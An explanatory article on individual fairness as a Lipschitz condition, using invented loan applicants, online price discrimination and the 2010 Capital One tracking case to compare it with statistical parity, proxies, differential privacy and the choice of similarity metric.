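# Individual fairness as a Lipschitz condition, and its limits in protecting groups of customers

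## Decisions about customers, and two ways to call them fair

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand receive similar decisions. The best-known version, from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), is an inequality requiring that the difference between two people's treatment not exceed the distance between them on an agreed measure of similarity. Group fairness standards instead compare averages, rates or whole distributions of outcomes between groups, such as women and men, and a firm can meet one kind of standard while failing the other.

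Two firms will serve as examples. A lender uses software to score each personal loan application, then uses the score to approve or refuse the loan and set an interest rate. An online seller uses software to estimate from browsing and purchase records how much each visitor would pay, then sets a price to match. Unlike the lender, the seller carries no risk of default. Both firms use a decision rule, a function that takes what the firm knows about a customer and returns a decision, a price, or a probability for each possible outcome.

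### Eight applicants and two rules

Suppose eight people apply to the lender, four from group A and four from group B. Each applicant's score is the percent chance that they will make every payment on time. For simplicity, we assume the scores are correct. The numbers are invented.

| Applicant | Score | Rate set by score | Rate set by rank within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90 | 7% | 8% |
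| A2 | 80 | 9% | 12% |
| A3 | 80 | 9% | 12% |
| A4 | 50 | 15% | 16% |
| **Average of A** | **75** | **10%** | **12%** |
| B1 | 80 | 9% | 8% |
| B2 | 50 | 15% | 12% |
| B3 | 50 | 15% | 12% |
| B4 | 40 | 17% | 16% |
| **Average of B** | **55** | **14%** | **12%** |

The score rule starts at 25% and subtracts 0.2 percentage points for each point of score. It looks fair when we compare individuals, because applicants with the same score pay the same rate. Everyone with a score of 80 pays 9%, and everyone with a score of 50 pays 15%. When we compare the groups, however, B pays four percentage points more on average, or $400 more a year on a debt of $10,000.

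Under the rank rule the lender sorts applicants within their own group and charges 8% to the best, 12% to the middle two and 16% to the last. The two groups now face the same spread of rates, which satisfies statistical parity, the requirement that outcomes have the same distribution in both groups. The lender's average rate is 12% under either rule. But A2 and B1 have the same score and pay 12% and 8%, and A2 pays as much as B2, whose score is 30 points lower. Charging all eight people 12% would satisfy both standards, but the lender would then not be using the score at all.

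The conflict arises because the two groups have different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that has the trait being predicted, here paying on time. It is 75% in group A and 55% in group B. Each point of difference adds a fifth of a percentage point, so the 20-point difference produces the four-point gap. If the scores had the same distribution in both groups, the score rule would have produced parity without anyone aiming for it. The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the difference in base rates, such as unequal wages or a history of refused credit.

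A gap between A and B matters legally only if somebody has decided to treat the distinction between them as important. A protected group is a set of people, defined for example by race or sex, whom law or policy shields from discrimination. For American credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1970s statute, lists the protected characteristics. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a creditor may not discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, nor because an applicant's income comes from public assistance or because the applicant has in good faith exercised certain consumer rights.

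Lawyers in the United States distinguish two ways of wronging such a group. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. The rank rule does this openly, since the rate for a given score depends on group membership. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. The score rule never mentions groups, yet its burden falls more heavily on B, so everything turns on the justification. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, set out how such a case runs in court: the plaintiff identifies a specific practice that produces a statistically significant disparity, and the lender must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate objective. In lending, they write, courts have accepted only one such objective, creditworthiness. A lender with correct scores would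 have a good answer. (Whether the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims at all has been in dispute since April 2026, when the Bureau ruled that it does not.)

The online seller is practicing price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices for the same product for reasons other than its cost. The usual reason is a difference in willingness to pay, the highest price at which a customer would still buy. Outside credit, American law mostly allows it. Steel and Angwin (2010), in *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only*, an investigation for The Wall Street Journal, described it as generally legal so long as it isn't based on race, gender or geography. But according to Coots and colleagues, courts have refused to let lenders justify a gap in loan prices between groups by "market forces", which include willingness to pay. For the seller, someone must still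 decide what "similar" means, such as whether two visitors are alike if they cost exactly the same to serve but one would pay $20 more.

### A limit on the slope

To check whether similar people receive similar decisions, we need to measure how similar two people are. A metric does this by assigning any two people x and y a distance d(x, y), which is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero from a person to herself. Two different people may also be at distance zero, in which case they count as alike. (Mathematicians usually forbid this, and also require that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.) An obvious metric for the lender is the gap between two people's scores. A1 and B4 are then 50 apart, and A2 and B1 are at distance zero.

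The other ingredient is the Lipschitz function, which takes its name from the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. Draw a graph with the score along the bottom and the interest rate up the side. Pick any two points on the curve and join them with a straight line. If no such line is ever steeper than some fixed limit, the function is Lipschitz. In symbols, with M(x) for the rate that x pays and L for the limit:

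|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

The score rule falls by 0.2 percentage points per point of score, so it passes with L = 0.2. The rank rule fails for every L, because A2 and B1 are at distance zero but their outcomes differ by four percentage points. A cut-off fails in a similar way. If the lender approves everyone with a score of 60 or more, an applicant at 59 is refused and an applicant at 60 gets a loan. With finer scores, the two applicants could be even closer, and their outcomes would differ just as much.

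A Lipschitz rule limits how quickly decisions can change as people become less similar, but it can still give very different decisions to people who are far apart. Similarly, a mountain road with a maximum gradient can still climb two thousand meters if it is long enough.

### Leaving the protected trait out of the data

An older and simpler idea of fair treatment is to keep the protected trait away from whoever decides. On this view, the lender's software cannot discriminate by race or sex if it is never given that information. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, or through blindness, and the title *Fairness Through Awareness* is a reply to it.

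But other data can reveal the trait. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loans with skin color left out. The system learns that people from one postal code often defaulted, and gives new applicants from there lower scores. If most residents of that postal code share a skin color, the bank has sorted applicants by skin color without recording it. A feature that stands in for a protected trait is a proxy, and the trait has a "redundant encoding" in the remaining data. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighborhoods because their residents are poor or people of color, worked the same way long before machine learning.

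A few weak clues can together make it very likely that an applicant belongs to a particular group. If the group makes up 20% of applicants, the odds that a random applicant belongs to it are 1 to 4. If a certain postal code is ten times as common among members as among others, the odds for an applicant who lives there are 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. If the applicant also has a surname that is five times as common among members, and surnames and addresses vary independently among members and among others, the odds rise to 50 to 4, or a probability of about 93%. American auditors infer race in much this way, by combining census figures on surnames with figures on neighborhoods.

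Language models now infer race more accurately than the surname-and-place method. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave several models the names and counties of 10,000 Florida voters, a quarter of them from each of four racial categories, and compared the answers with the race the voters had reported. The best model was right for 83.8% of voters, compared with 68.2% for the surname-and-place method. The gap was much larger among Black voters, 81.7% against 48.8%, probably because the models could draw on first names. A lender's software need not act on what a name reveals, but some software does. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage paperwork, checks whether agents classify a money transfer as coming from abroad. Across seven models, they did so in 15.7% of cases when the name on the transfer was English and in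 74.0% when it was not. The name was enough to bring national origin, a protected characteristic, into the classification.

Proxies for the trait can be hard to detect, and a lender that deletes them all ends up with poor predictions, which also harm people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as features that can carry the same information as the trait itself, and points out that a feature may identify only part of a group, so a test of overall correlation can miss it. A combination of features can also reveal a trait that no single feature does. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) mentions browsing history as a guide to gender. Other proxies are easy to identify but useful to the lender. The length of a credit history, for example, helps predict repayment but is also a reasonably good indicator of age.

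Blindness can even harm a group it should protect. Coots and colleagues audited 79,251 loans made in 2019 by an online lending platform that didn't use race or gender in its decisions. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn about the same, and a group whose loans earn more has probably paid too much. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a blind model on the same data. It erred against women by overestimating their risk and in favor of Black borrowers by underestimating theirs. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors but would break fair lending law.

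### Credit card offers on the web

The 2012 definition grew out of a worry about one kind of blind system. In August 2010 Steel and Angwin reported that Capital One, an American bank, used calculations by a tracking company, [x+1], to choose which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website. The process took about a fifth of a second. [x+1] scanned the data passing between the visitor's computer and the site, worked out a ZIP code, and used a scheme from the market research firm Nielsen to place the visitor in one of 66 demographic groups. It then looked for similar types among the bank's existing customers and guessed which cards would suit the visitor.

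The reporters asked eight people to visit the page. A young mother in Colorado Springs, whom the system had put in a group labeled "White Picket Fences", saw some of the bank's least generous cards, meant for people with average credit. A building contractor in another Colorado town saw a platinum card with no annual fee and an initial interest rate of 0%. Neither had entered any personal information. The system's guesses were often good, and both visitors thought their offers reasonable. But a white woman in North Carolina, married to a Black man, objected to a profile suggesting that she might buy rap music and read a hip-hop magazine.

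[x+1] told the reporters that its credit card services used no data on gender, ethnicity or age. Capital One said that it did not use the system in lending decisions and that visitors were free to apply for any card. Eight testers could not show that minority visitors were getting worse offers, and the article did not allege it. But the elements that could produce that result were present: a ZIP code, a demographic label and a different set of terms for each label. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which helped to enforce fair lending rules, said that companies could lawfully suggest products, but that steering members of a minority with solid credit toward cards with higher rates could break the law.

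Dwork and colleagues open their paper with this case, and the official's complaint, like their definition, compares individuals. A minority customer with solid credit sees a worse card than somebody else with solid credit. The two are alike in the respect that matters, so a rule that bounds the difference in treatment by the distance between them forbids this, whatever proxies the tracking company has used. Dwork and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold even if nobody trusted the bank, which could pursue its profit as it liked within the limit.

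Another possible complaint was that minority visitors saw worse cards on average because they had lower credit scores on average, even if every pair of similar people was treated alike. The eight loan applicants show the same pattern. The score rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition for all 28 pairs of applicants, yet group B pays four percentage points more. Does treating similar individuals alike protect the groups they belong to?

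## The definition: similar people receive similar decisions

The answer depends on what exactly the condition limits. So far we have applied it to a number, the interest rate, but many decisions are not numbers. A lender approves or refuses, and a bank shows a visitor one card out of several. Dwork and colleagues therefore state the condition in terms of probabilities. Their decision rule M gives each person a probability for every possible outcome, and it satisfies the condition if

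D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

Here Mx is the list of probabilities of each possible decision for x. If the lender approves x with probability 0.9, Mx consists of 0.9 for approval and 0.1 for refusal. D measures how far apart two such lists are, and d is the similarity metric, the distance between the two people for the task at hand. The slope limit L no longer appears because we can build it into d. Limiting the slope to 0.2 per score point is the same as counting each score point as a distance of 0.2 and limiting the slope to 1.

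The condition is strict because it applies to every pair. A lender with eight applicants has to satisfy it for all 28 pairs, and a single violation breaks it. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) still gives this as the canonical formulation of individual fairness, though several newer methods enforce it only among close neighbors, partly to save computation. That can weaken the condition, depending on how people are spread out. If a chain of close neighbors connects two applicants, and the distances along the chain add up to the distance between them, the limits on neighbors already imply the limit on the pair. But if two distant applicants have nobody between them, a neighbors-only rule doesn't limit how differently they are treated.

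### Why the decisions involve chance

The cut-off at 60 gives opposite decisions to some very similar applicants, and moving it only changes which applicants those are. When applicants can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, every yes-or-no rule has this problem unless it gives everyone the same answer. Choosing at random among several cut-offs reduces the difference in similar applicants' chances of approval but does not remove it. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, proved that if a lender picks at random from N yes-or-no rules, some very similar applicants will still differ by about 1/N in their chance of approval, or about ten percentage points with ten rules.

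The lender can instead raise the chance of approval gradually with the score. Suppose it refuses everyone below 50, approves everyone at 70 or above, and in between adds five percentage points to the chance of approval for each point above 50. The applicant at 59 now has a 45% chance, and the applicant at 60 has a 50% chance.

How the lender draws lots affects how often similar applicants receive different answers. Take two applicants whose chances of approval are 0.9 and 0.8. If the lender makes a separate draw for each, they receive different answers with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The lender could also draw a single random number between 0 and 1 and approve everyone whose chance is at least that high. The two applicants then receive different answers only if the number falls between 0.8 and 0.9, which has probability 0.1. Wu and colleagues showed that no other method preserves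 the condition better. The drawback is that applicants' outcomes become correlated. If every applicant has a chance of 0.5, the lender approves all of them or none.

Many people will find it odd to call a lottery fair. As Wu and colleagues note, the lender may treat the same person differently on a second application. Once the lender has drawn its number, somebody still narrowly misses the loan, just as with a fixed cut-off. The condition applies only to people's chances before the draw, so those who lose have no claim under it.

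### Two measures of the difference in treatment

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. The simpler one is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes and halves the sum. For approval chances of 0.9 and 0.8, the chances of refusal are 0.1 and 0.2, so

D = ½ (|0.9 − 0.8| + |0.1 − 0.2|) = 0.1.

Total variation is also the largest gap between the two people's chances of any outcome or set of outcomes, such as being shown one of the bank's three worst cards.

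The other choice compares ratios. For each outcome, it divides the larger probability by the smaller one and takes the natural logarithm, then keeps the largest result. Approval gives log(0.9/0.8), about 0.12, and refusal gives log(0.2/0.1), about 0.69, so D is 0.69. By this measure the two applicants receive very different treatment, because one is twice as likely as the other to be refused.

The measures differ most for rare outcomes. If one applicant has a 0.1% risk of refusal and another has a 1% risk, total variation is only 0.009, but the log-ratio is log(10), about 2.3. When the rare outcome is serious, such as a report to a fraud department, the log-ratio seems closer to what the second applicant would complain about. The log-ratio is also stricter, because any rule that satisfies the condition with it also satisfies the condition with total variation for the same d, but the reverse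 is not always true.

The metric between people has to suit the measure used to compare their treatment. Total variation never exceeds 1, so two people at distance 1 or more can be treated in any way, and whoever designs the metric must scale it so that only very dissimilar people are that far apart. The log-ratio has no upper limit, so it constrains treatment at any finite distance, though only weakly at large ones. At a distance of 3, one person's chance of an outcome may be up to about 20 times the other's. If one person has no chance of some outcome, nobody at a finite distance from them may have any chance of it. For example, if all applicants are at finite distances from one another, a lender that is certain to refuse one must refuse them all.

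### The lender's best rule

Many rules satisfy the condition. The easiest is a constant rule, which satisfies it whatever the metric. The flat rate of 12% for all eight applicants is a constant rule, and so is refusing every applicant. But de Raaij (2026) remarks in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, that such a rule would probably be useless.

Dwork and colleagues leave the choice among permitted rules to the vendor, their term for the firm that wants to sort people. The vendor assigns a loss to each person and outcome, which measures how bad it would be for the vendor to give that person that outcome. The task is then to choose the probabilities that minimize the average expected loss while respecting the limit for every pair of people.

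This is a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to minimize and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns, and computers can solve it efficiently. For yes-or-no decisions with total variation, if p(x) is the chance that the lender approves x, the constraints are p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x, y) for each pair, in both directions, with every p between 0 and 1. With the log-ratio, the chance of each outcome for x may be at most e^d(x, y) times the chance for y. That constraint is also linear, because the vendor cannot change d(x, y).

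The program grows quickly, however. Eight applicants give 56 inequalities, and 10,000 applicants give about 100 million. A rule for every possible applicant would require an even larger program, since just thirty yes-or-no facts about a person allow for more than a billion different applicants. The lender could instead solve the program for a sample, but extending the answer to everyone else is a further problem.

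A case with three applicants shows what the solutions look like. Let x, y and z stand in a row, with d(x, y) = d(y, z) = 0.1 and d(x, z) = 0.2. The lender wants to approve x and refuse z, and doesn't mind what happens to y. Refusing x costs it 1 and approving z costs it 1. The expected total loss is

(1 − p(x)) + p(z) = 1 − (p(x) − p(z)).

Only the gap between the chances for x and z matters to the lender. With total variation, that gap can be at most 0.2, so the smallest possible loss is 0.8. At that loss, the chance for y has to lie exactly halfway between the other two, because it must be within 0.1 of both.

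| Rule | p(x) | p(y) | p(z) | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the lender would do without the condition | 1 | any | 0 | 0 |
| Generous | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Strict | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The generous, middling and strict rules are equally good for the lender and equally fair by the definition, but they treat applicants very differently. Applicant z has an 80% chance of a loan under the generous rule and no chance under the strict one. The condition limits how far apart people's chances may be, but not how high they are. That depends on the lender's costs. If approving z costs slightly more than refusing x, the strict rule becomes the only best one, and if it costs slightly less, the generous rule does.

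With the same distances, the log-ratio rules out both of these extremes, since each makes an outcome impossible for one applicant and possible for another. The lender's best option is to approve x with a probability of about 0.55, y with about 0.50 and z with about 0.45. The gap between x and z shrinks to just under 0.1, and the loss rises to about 0.90. A metric that seems reasonable with one measure can leave the lender almost unable to treat applicants differently with the other.

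### Prices and loan amounts

When the decision is a number, the firm doesn't need a lottery, because numbers can already change gradually. For a price p(x), the condition is the one already given for interest rates, with λ as the limit on the slope:

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ λ · d(x, y) for every pair of customers x and y.

At λ = 0, everyone pays the same price. As λ grows, the limit loosens until the condition requires equal prices only for customers at distance zero.

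The effect of λ depends on the units of d. Suppose the online seller measures the distance between two visitors by the difference in what it costs to serve them, in dollars. With λ = 1, a visitor who costs $2 more to serve may pay at most $2 more, and two visitors who cost the same must pay the same, even if one wants the product much more. With λ = 5, the first pair's prices may differ by up to $10. If the seller now records costs in cents but keeps prices in dollars and λ = 1, the same $2 difference becomes a distance of 200 and permits a price gap of $200. A regulator that sets λ but lets the seller choose the units of d therefore puts no limit on the price gap between visitors whose costs differ.

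The effect of a limit on price gaps also depends on the price. A permitted gap of $10 is tight for a laptop and very loose for a paperback. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models*, make this point about fixed limits in general, noting that a regulator would need a different one for each product. One remedy is to limit the ratio of the prices instead, as *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) does for customers who differ only in a sensitive trait. If the lower premium must be at least 90% of the higher, premiums of $90 and $100 pass, and so do $900 and $1,000. That rule doesn't limit price differences between other pairs of customers, but a seller could also make the full Lipschitz condition independent of price levels by applying it to the logarithm of the price.

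For insurance, *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) suggests basing d on the actuarial risk score, a natural choice because it represents a policyholder's expected loss. To evaluate a pricing model, the paper measures how sharply premiums change between similar policyholders and reports the 95th percentile. This test is practical but weaker than the original definition, since the largest 5% of changes could be of any size.

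The limit costs the seller revenue, and Das, Dhamal and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness in Feature-Based Pricing for Monopoly Markets*, worked out how much. They divide customers into segments and compare the revenue from the best unrestricted prices with the revenue from the best prices that satisfy the condition. Their main result assumes that revenue from each segment is a concave function of the price, so that each further dollar on the price adds less than the one before. The ratio of the two revenues is then at most

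2 / (1 + g/w),

where w is the width of the range of possible prices and g is the price gap that the condition permits between the two closest segments (if g exceeds w, the ratio is 1). If prices can range over $100 and the closest segments may differ by $20, the ratio is at most 1.67, and the seller keeps at least 60% of its revenue.

Without the assumption of concavity, the loss can be much larger. Das and colleagues claim that it then has no upper limit. This is true when there are many segments, but not in the two-segment market they argue from, where the seller can always keep at least half its revenue by charging everybody the price that suits the more lucrative segment. For example, a market with many segments might have 512 customers who would pay exactly $1, 256 who would pay $2, 128 who would pay $4, and so on up to a single customer who would pay $512. Separate prices bring in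 $512 from each of the ten segments, or $5,120 in total. No single price brings in more than $1,023, and adding more segments in the same pattern makes the ratio worse.

Loan amounts work the same way as prices. In an example from Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, a lender can tell good borrowers, who are 11 out of 12 applicants, from bad ones. It gains $1.20 on each dollar lent to a good borrower and loses each dollar lent to a bad one. The metric allows the two types' loans to differ by at most half of the maximum loan. The lender earns the most under this limit by lending the full amount to good borrowers and half to bad ones, which reduces its profit by about 4%. If the proportions were reversed, it would earn the most by lending nothing to bad borrowers and half the maximum to good ones. The proportion of each type therefore determines whether the lender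 meets the condition by lending more to bad borrowers or less to good ones.

### Later processing and repeated decisions

A firm rarely acts on a model's output directly. It may turn a score into a category and a category into an offer. If the first step satisfies the condition, with either measure of D, the final result does too, as long as the later steps use only the first step's output. Suppose a randomized rule assigns visitors to categories, and the bank shows its best card to everyone in categories 1 and 2. The difference between two visitors' chances of seeing that card is the difference between their chances of landing in category 1 or 2, which the condition already limits. If the bank uses a visitor's browsing history again when choosing the card, the guarantee no longer holds.

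The guarantee also does not cover several decisions taken together. Suppose that x and y are at distance 0.1, and two lenders independently approve x with a chance of 0.9 and y with a chance of 0.8. Each lender satisfies the condition. But if buying a house requires loans from both, x succeeds with a chance of 0.81 and y with a chance of 0.64, a gap of 0.17, which exceeds the distance between them. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that rules which are fair in isolation do not necessarily form a fair system, and that components which seem unfair can sometimes form a fair one.

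A similar difficulty arises because the definition treats all decisions as if the firm made them at once. A lender in a new market has to learn who repays. If it must treat next year's applicants as it treated similar people this year, it has to keep repeating its early mistakes. Gupta and Kamble proved that, except in trivial cases, its losses then grow in proportion to the number of applicants. They propose a one-sided rule under which later applicants may do better than similar people did earlier, but not worse by more than the permitted difference. The lender can then start with small loans for everyone and raise the amounts as it learns.

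### Differential privacy and the cost of many dimensions

The condition has a close relative in the protection of data. Differential privacy, which Dwork helped to invent in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about one person from the published results of a database. The publisher adds randomness to each answer, so that the answer would have been almost as likely without that person's record. Formally, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible answers,

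Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of an answer by a factor of at most about 1.105. If we take logarithms, we see that differential privacy is a special case of the Lipschitz condition, with databases in place of people. D is the log-ratio, and the distance between two databases is ε times the number of records in which they differ.

Later work on privacy made the same generalization. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) replaces the count of records with any metric that suits the application, and uses ε to rescale it, much like λ for prices. The problem of units arises here too, and *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) warns that the metric and its scale must be specified together with ε. The original version of differential privacy only requires counting records, which anyone can do, but lenders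 have no such obvious way to measure the distance between two applicants.

Dwork and colleagues also borrowed a technique from privacy research to find out how much the condition costs a vendor. Suppose the vendor would like to know exactly who each customer is, but the rule returns a stand-in, a person drawn at random from the population. The vendor's loss is the distance between the customer and the stand-in. Always returning the customer herself would cost nothing, but it would break the condition, because two very similar customers would then have entirely different outcomes. The exponential mechanism is a compromise. It picks the stand-in y for customer x with a probability proportional to e^(−d(x, y)/2), so that near neighbors are the most likely choices. (Dwork and colleagues leave out the 2. Without it the rule can exceed the permitted log-ratio by a factor of two, though the correction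 changes only the constants in their results.)

The loss grows with the number of dimensions in the metric. If customers differ only in a credit score and are spaced one unit apart along a very long line, the stand-in is about 1.9 units away on average. If they differ in ten such attributes and we add up the differences, the average distance is about 19 units. This happens because each customer has many more near neighbors in ten dimensions, and the mechanism spreads its choices over all of them.

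For metrics in general, Dwork and colleagues use the doubling dimension, the smallest k such that 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball. They proved that if no two people are too close together, the exponential mechanism's average loss stays below a bound that grows exponentially with k, or slightly faster. They also proved that for some metrics, every rule that satisfies the log-ratio condition has a loss at least proportional to k, but they left open whether the upper bound could be improved. Either way, a vendor that wants detailed knowledge of its customers loses more when the metric compares them on dozens of separate attributes than on one score.

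### Data owner, vendor and public body

Dwork and colleagues divide the work among three parties so that the guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the bank. In their example, the tracking company [x+1] is the data owner. It holds the information about visitors, and everyone trusts it to follow the rule. Capital One is the vendor. The third party, a public body, supplies the metric, which a regulator might impose or a civil rights organization might propose. The metric is public, and anyone may argue for changing it.

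The vendor expresses its preferences through the loss function, but no choice of loss function can make the difference in treatment between two visitors larger than the metric allows. The data owner solves the linear program and assigns each visitor to a category at random, using the probabilities in the solution. The bank then decides what to offer each category. The guarantee holds because the bank sees nothing else about the visitor.

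Because the metric is separate from the decision rule, it can also use information that the rule does not have. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) mentions sensitive traits, which the metric's designers may be able to see even when the law or practical obstacles keep the firm that builds the model from seeing them. An auditor with such a metric could also test a finished rule by looking for pairs of people whose treatment differs by more than the distance between them.

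The scheme's weak point is the trusted data owner. In the 2010 case, [x+1] was working for Capital One and had a strong incentive to please it. A lender that collects its own application forms is both data owner and vendor, so only an outside check can replace the missing separation between the two roles. The scheme also assumes that the public body can supply a distance for every pair of people. Kim and colleagues point out that even writing down such a metric could be infeasible for a large population, and *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) identifies the need for full access to the metric as what has kept individual fairness from wide use.

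## What the condition rules out and what it permits

If a public body has supplied a metric that everyone accepts, each customer has a claim against the firm, and she can prove a violation by comparing herself with one other person. Under the rank rule, A2 pays 12% while B1, with the same score, pays 8%, and nothing about the other six applicants could excuse the difference. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What’s Individual about Individual Fairness?* that this kind of evidence distinguishes individual standards from group standards. When a firm breaks an individual standard, a small set of people, here two, is enough to prove it, whoever else is in the population. A violation of statistical parity can't be proved this way, because one person joining or leaving the population can change the result. If B4 withdraws her application, group B's average under the score rule falls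 from 14% to 13%, though nobody's rate has changed.

A comparison also helps tell an unfair decision from a mistaken one. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, a university rejects an applicant who later graduates with distinction elsewhere. Her later success suggests the university misjudged her. If she can name a friend from the same school whom the university accepted with lower grades, she has a better case that it treated her unfairly.

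But the condition doesn't identify which of the two people the firm has wronged. The lender could resolve A2's complaint by lowering her rate or by raising B1's. Ben-David and colleagues describe a firm that accepts only one person from a group of similar people. If the group has ten people, the nine refused have a complaint, but the smallest correction is to refuse the tenth too, which makes that person worse off and nobody better off. They prefer definitions that make clear who was wronged, such as meritocratic fairness, under which a firm may not prefer a less qualified person to a more qualified one.

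Another advantage is that nobody has to list the groups that deserve protection, so the condition also covers people whom no list mentions. The 2025 survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* recommends individual fairness when a firm has no demographic data or leaves it out for privacy. But the survey warns that requiring consistency may restrict predictions for some subgroups more than for others, which could widen the gaps between them.

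The oldest argument for the condition is that it captures the maxim "treat like cases alike", which goes back to Aristotle. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, illustrates the condition's appeal with two college applicants who have similar grades and test scores and attended the same high school. The admissions software gives one a score of 0.9 and the other, who comes from a less wealthy family, 0.7. If wealth is irrelevant to admission, the metric might put the applicants 0.01 apart, and the 0.2 difference in their scores would then break the condition.

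Critics call the maxim empty because, as *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* puts the complaint, it gives no guidance until we add a test of which likenesses are relevant. Dwork and colleagues use the metric as that test, though Fleisher and others doubt that anyone can identify the relevant likenesses without first deciding what is fair. Even so, the maxim has some content of its own. In *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) formalized it and derived from it Aristotle's principle of proportionality and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity.

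### Three failures of statistical parity

Dwork and colleagues also argue for the condition by showing what a firm can do to individuals while maintaining statistical parity. In one case, which they call reduced utility, a minority's culture steers its most talented students toward engineering and its less talented ones toward finance, while the majority's culture does the opposite. An employer who wants the most talented people but is unaware of this difference recruits from economics. It can hire the same share of each group and still miss the best minority candidates.

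The condition helps here only if the metric puts a talented minority engineer close to a talented majority economist. The metric's designers therefore need to know each person's group, because the same degree means different things in the two groups. If the metric counted a degree the same way in both groups, the condition would permit the employer's choice.

In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a firm selects unqualified members of a group so that it can later say the group isn't worth the effort. A less malicious firm might select members at random, with the same result. Dwork and colleagues describe a hiring version in which auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether it invites the strongest ones.

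The eight loan applicants show how far a firm could go. Let the distance between two applicants be the gap between their scores divided by 50, so that the highest and the lowest are at distance 1. The lender approves them with these chances:

| Applicant | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 90 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Chance of approval | 100% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

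The average chance is 70% in both groups, so parity holds. In group A the chances rise with the score, and in group B they fall. Within each group, no two people's chances differ by more than the distance between them. The rule violates the condition only across groups. A2 and B1 are at distance zero, but A2 has an 80% chance and B1 has a 20% chance. The protection therefore depends on the distances between groups. If the metric put every member of A at distance 1 from every member of B, this rule would satisfy the condition.

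Subset targeting works because parity for a group doesn't imply parity for its subgroups. An advertiser shows a product to minority members who are likely to want it and to majority members who are very unlikely to. Both groups see the advertisement equally often, but a click on it is a strong sign that the visitor belongs to the minority. If the metric measures interest in the product in the same way for everyone, the condition prevents this, because two equally interested people must have the same chance of seeing the advertisement.

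A similar tactic works within a protected group. An advertiser could reach HIV-positive people and everyone else at the same rate, but concentrate on the HIV-positive people with AIDS. Dwork and colleagues left open whether the Lipschitz condition, with a suitable metric, would hide such information better than parity does.

### Six practices and what the metric must do

In an appendix, Dwork and colleagues list six discriminatory practices they want to prevent. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) examines when the condition would detect each one, which always depends on the metric.

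| Practice | What the firm does | What the metric must do |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant explicit discrimination | Checks for membership in a protected group and gives members worse outcomes | Give membership no weight in itself |
| Redundant encoding | Replaces that check with a proxy that is practically equivalent | Give the proxy no weight either |
| Redlining | Denies services to whole neighborhoods because of who lives there | Put equally creditworthy people from different neighborhoods close together |
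| Cutting off a segment | Stops serving a segment in which the protected group is overrepresented, even if it is not a majority there | Put people in the segment close to customers whom the firm still serves |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Favors the wrong members of the group | Measure qualifications on the same scale in every group |
| Reverse tokenism | Refuses one excellent non-member, so that it can point to that person when a member complains | Put that person close to other excellent non-members |

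The condition applies to the pattern of decisions, whatever the software does internally. As Eva points out, that makes explicit discrimination, redundant encoding and redlining the same problem. It also means that a metric can disable the protection against all three at once. If group membership helps to predict default, and the metric's designers weight traits by how well they predict it, members and non-members will end up far apart, and the firm may treat them very differently. (Eva also argues that group standards can detect the same practices.)

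Only reverse tokenism can be detected without comparing members of different groups. The firm treats one excellent non-member much worse than similar non-members, so distances among non-members are enough to detect it.

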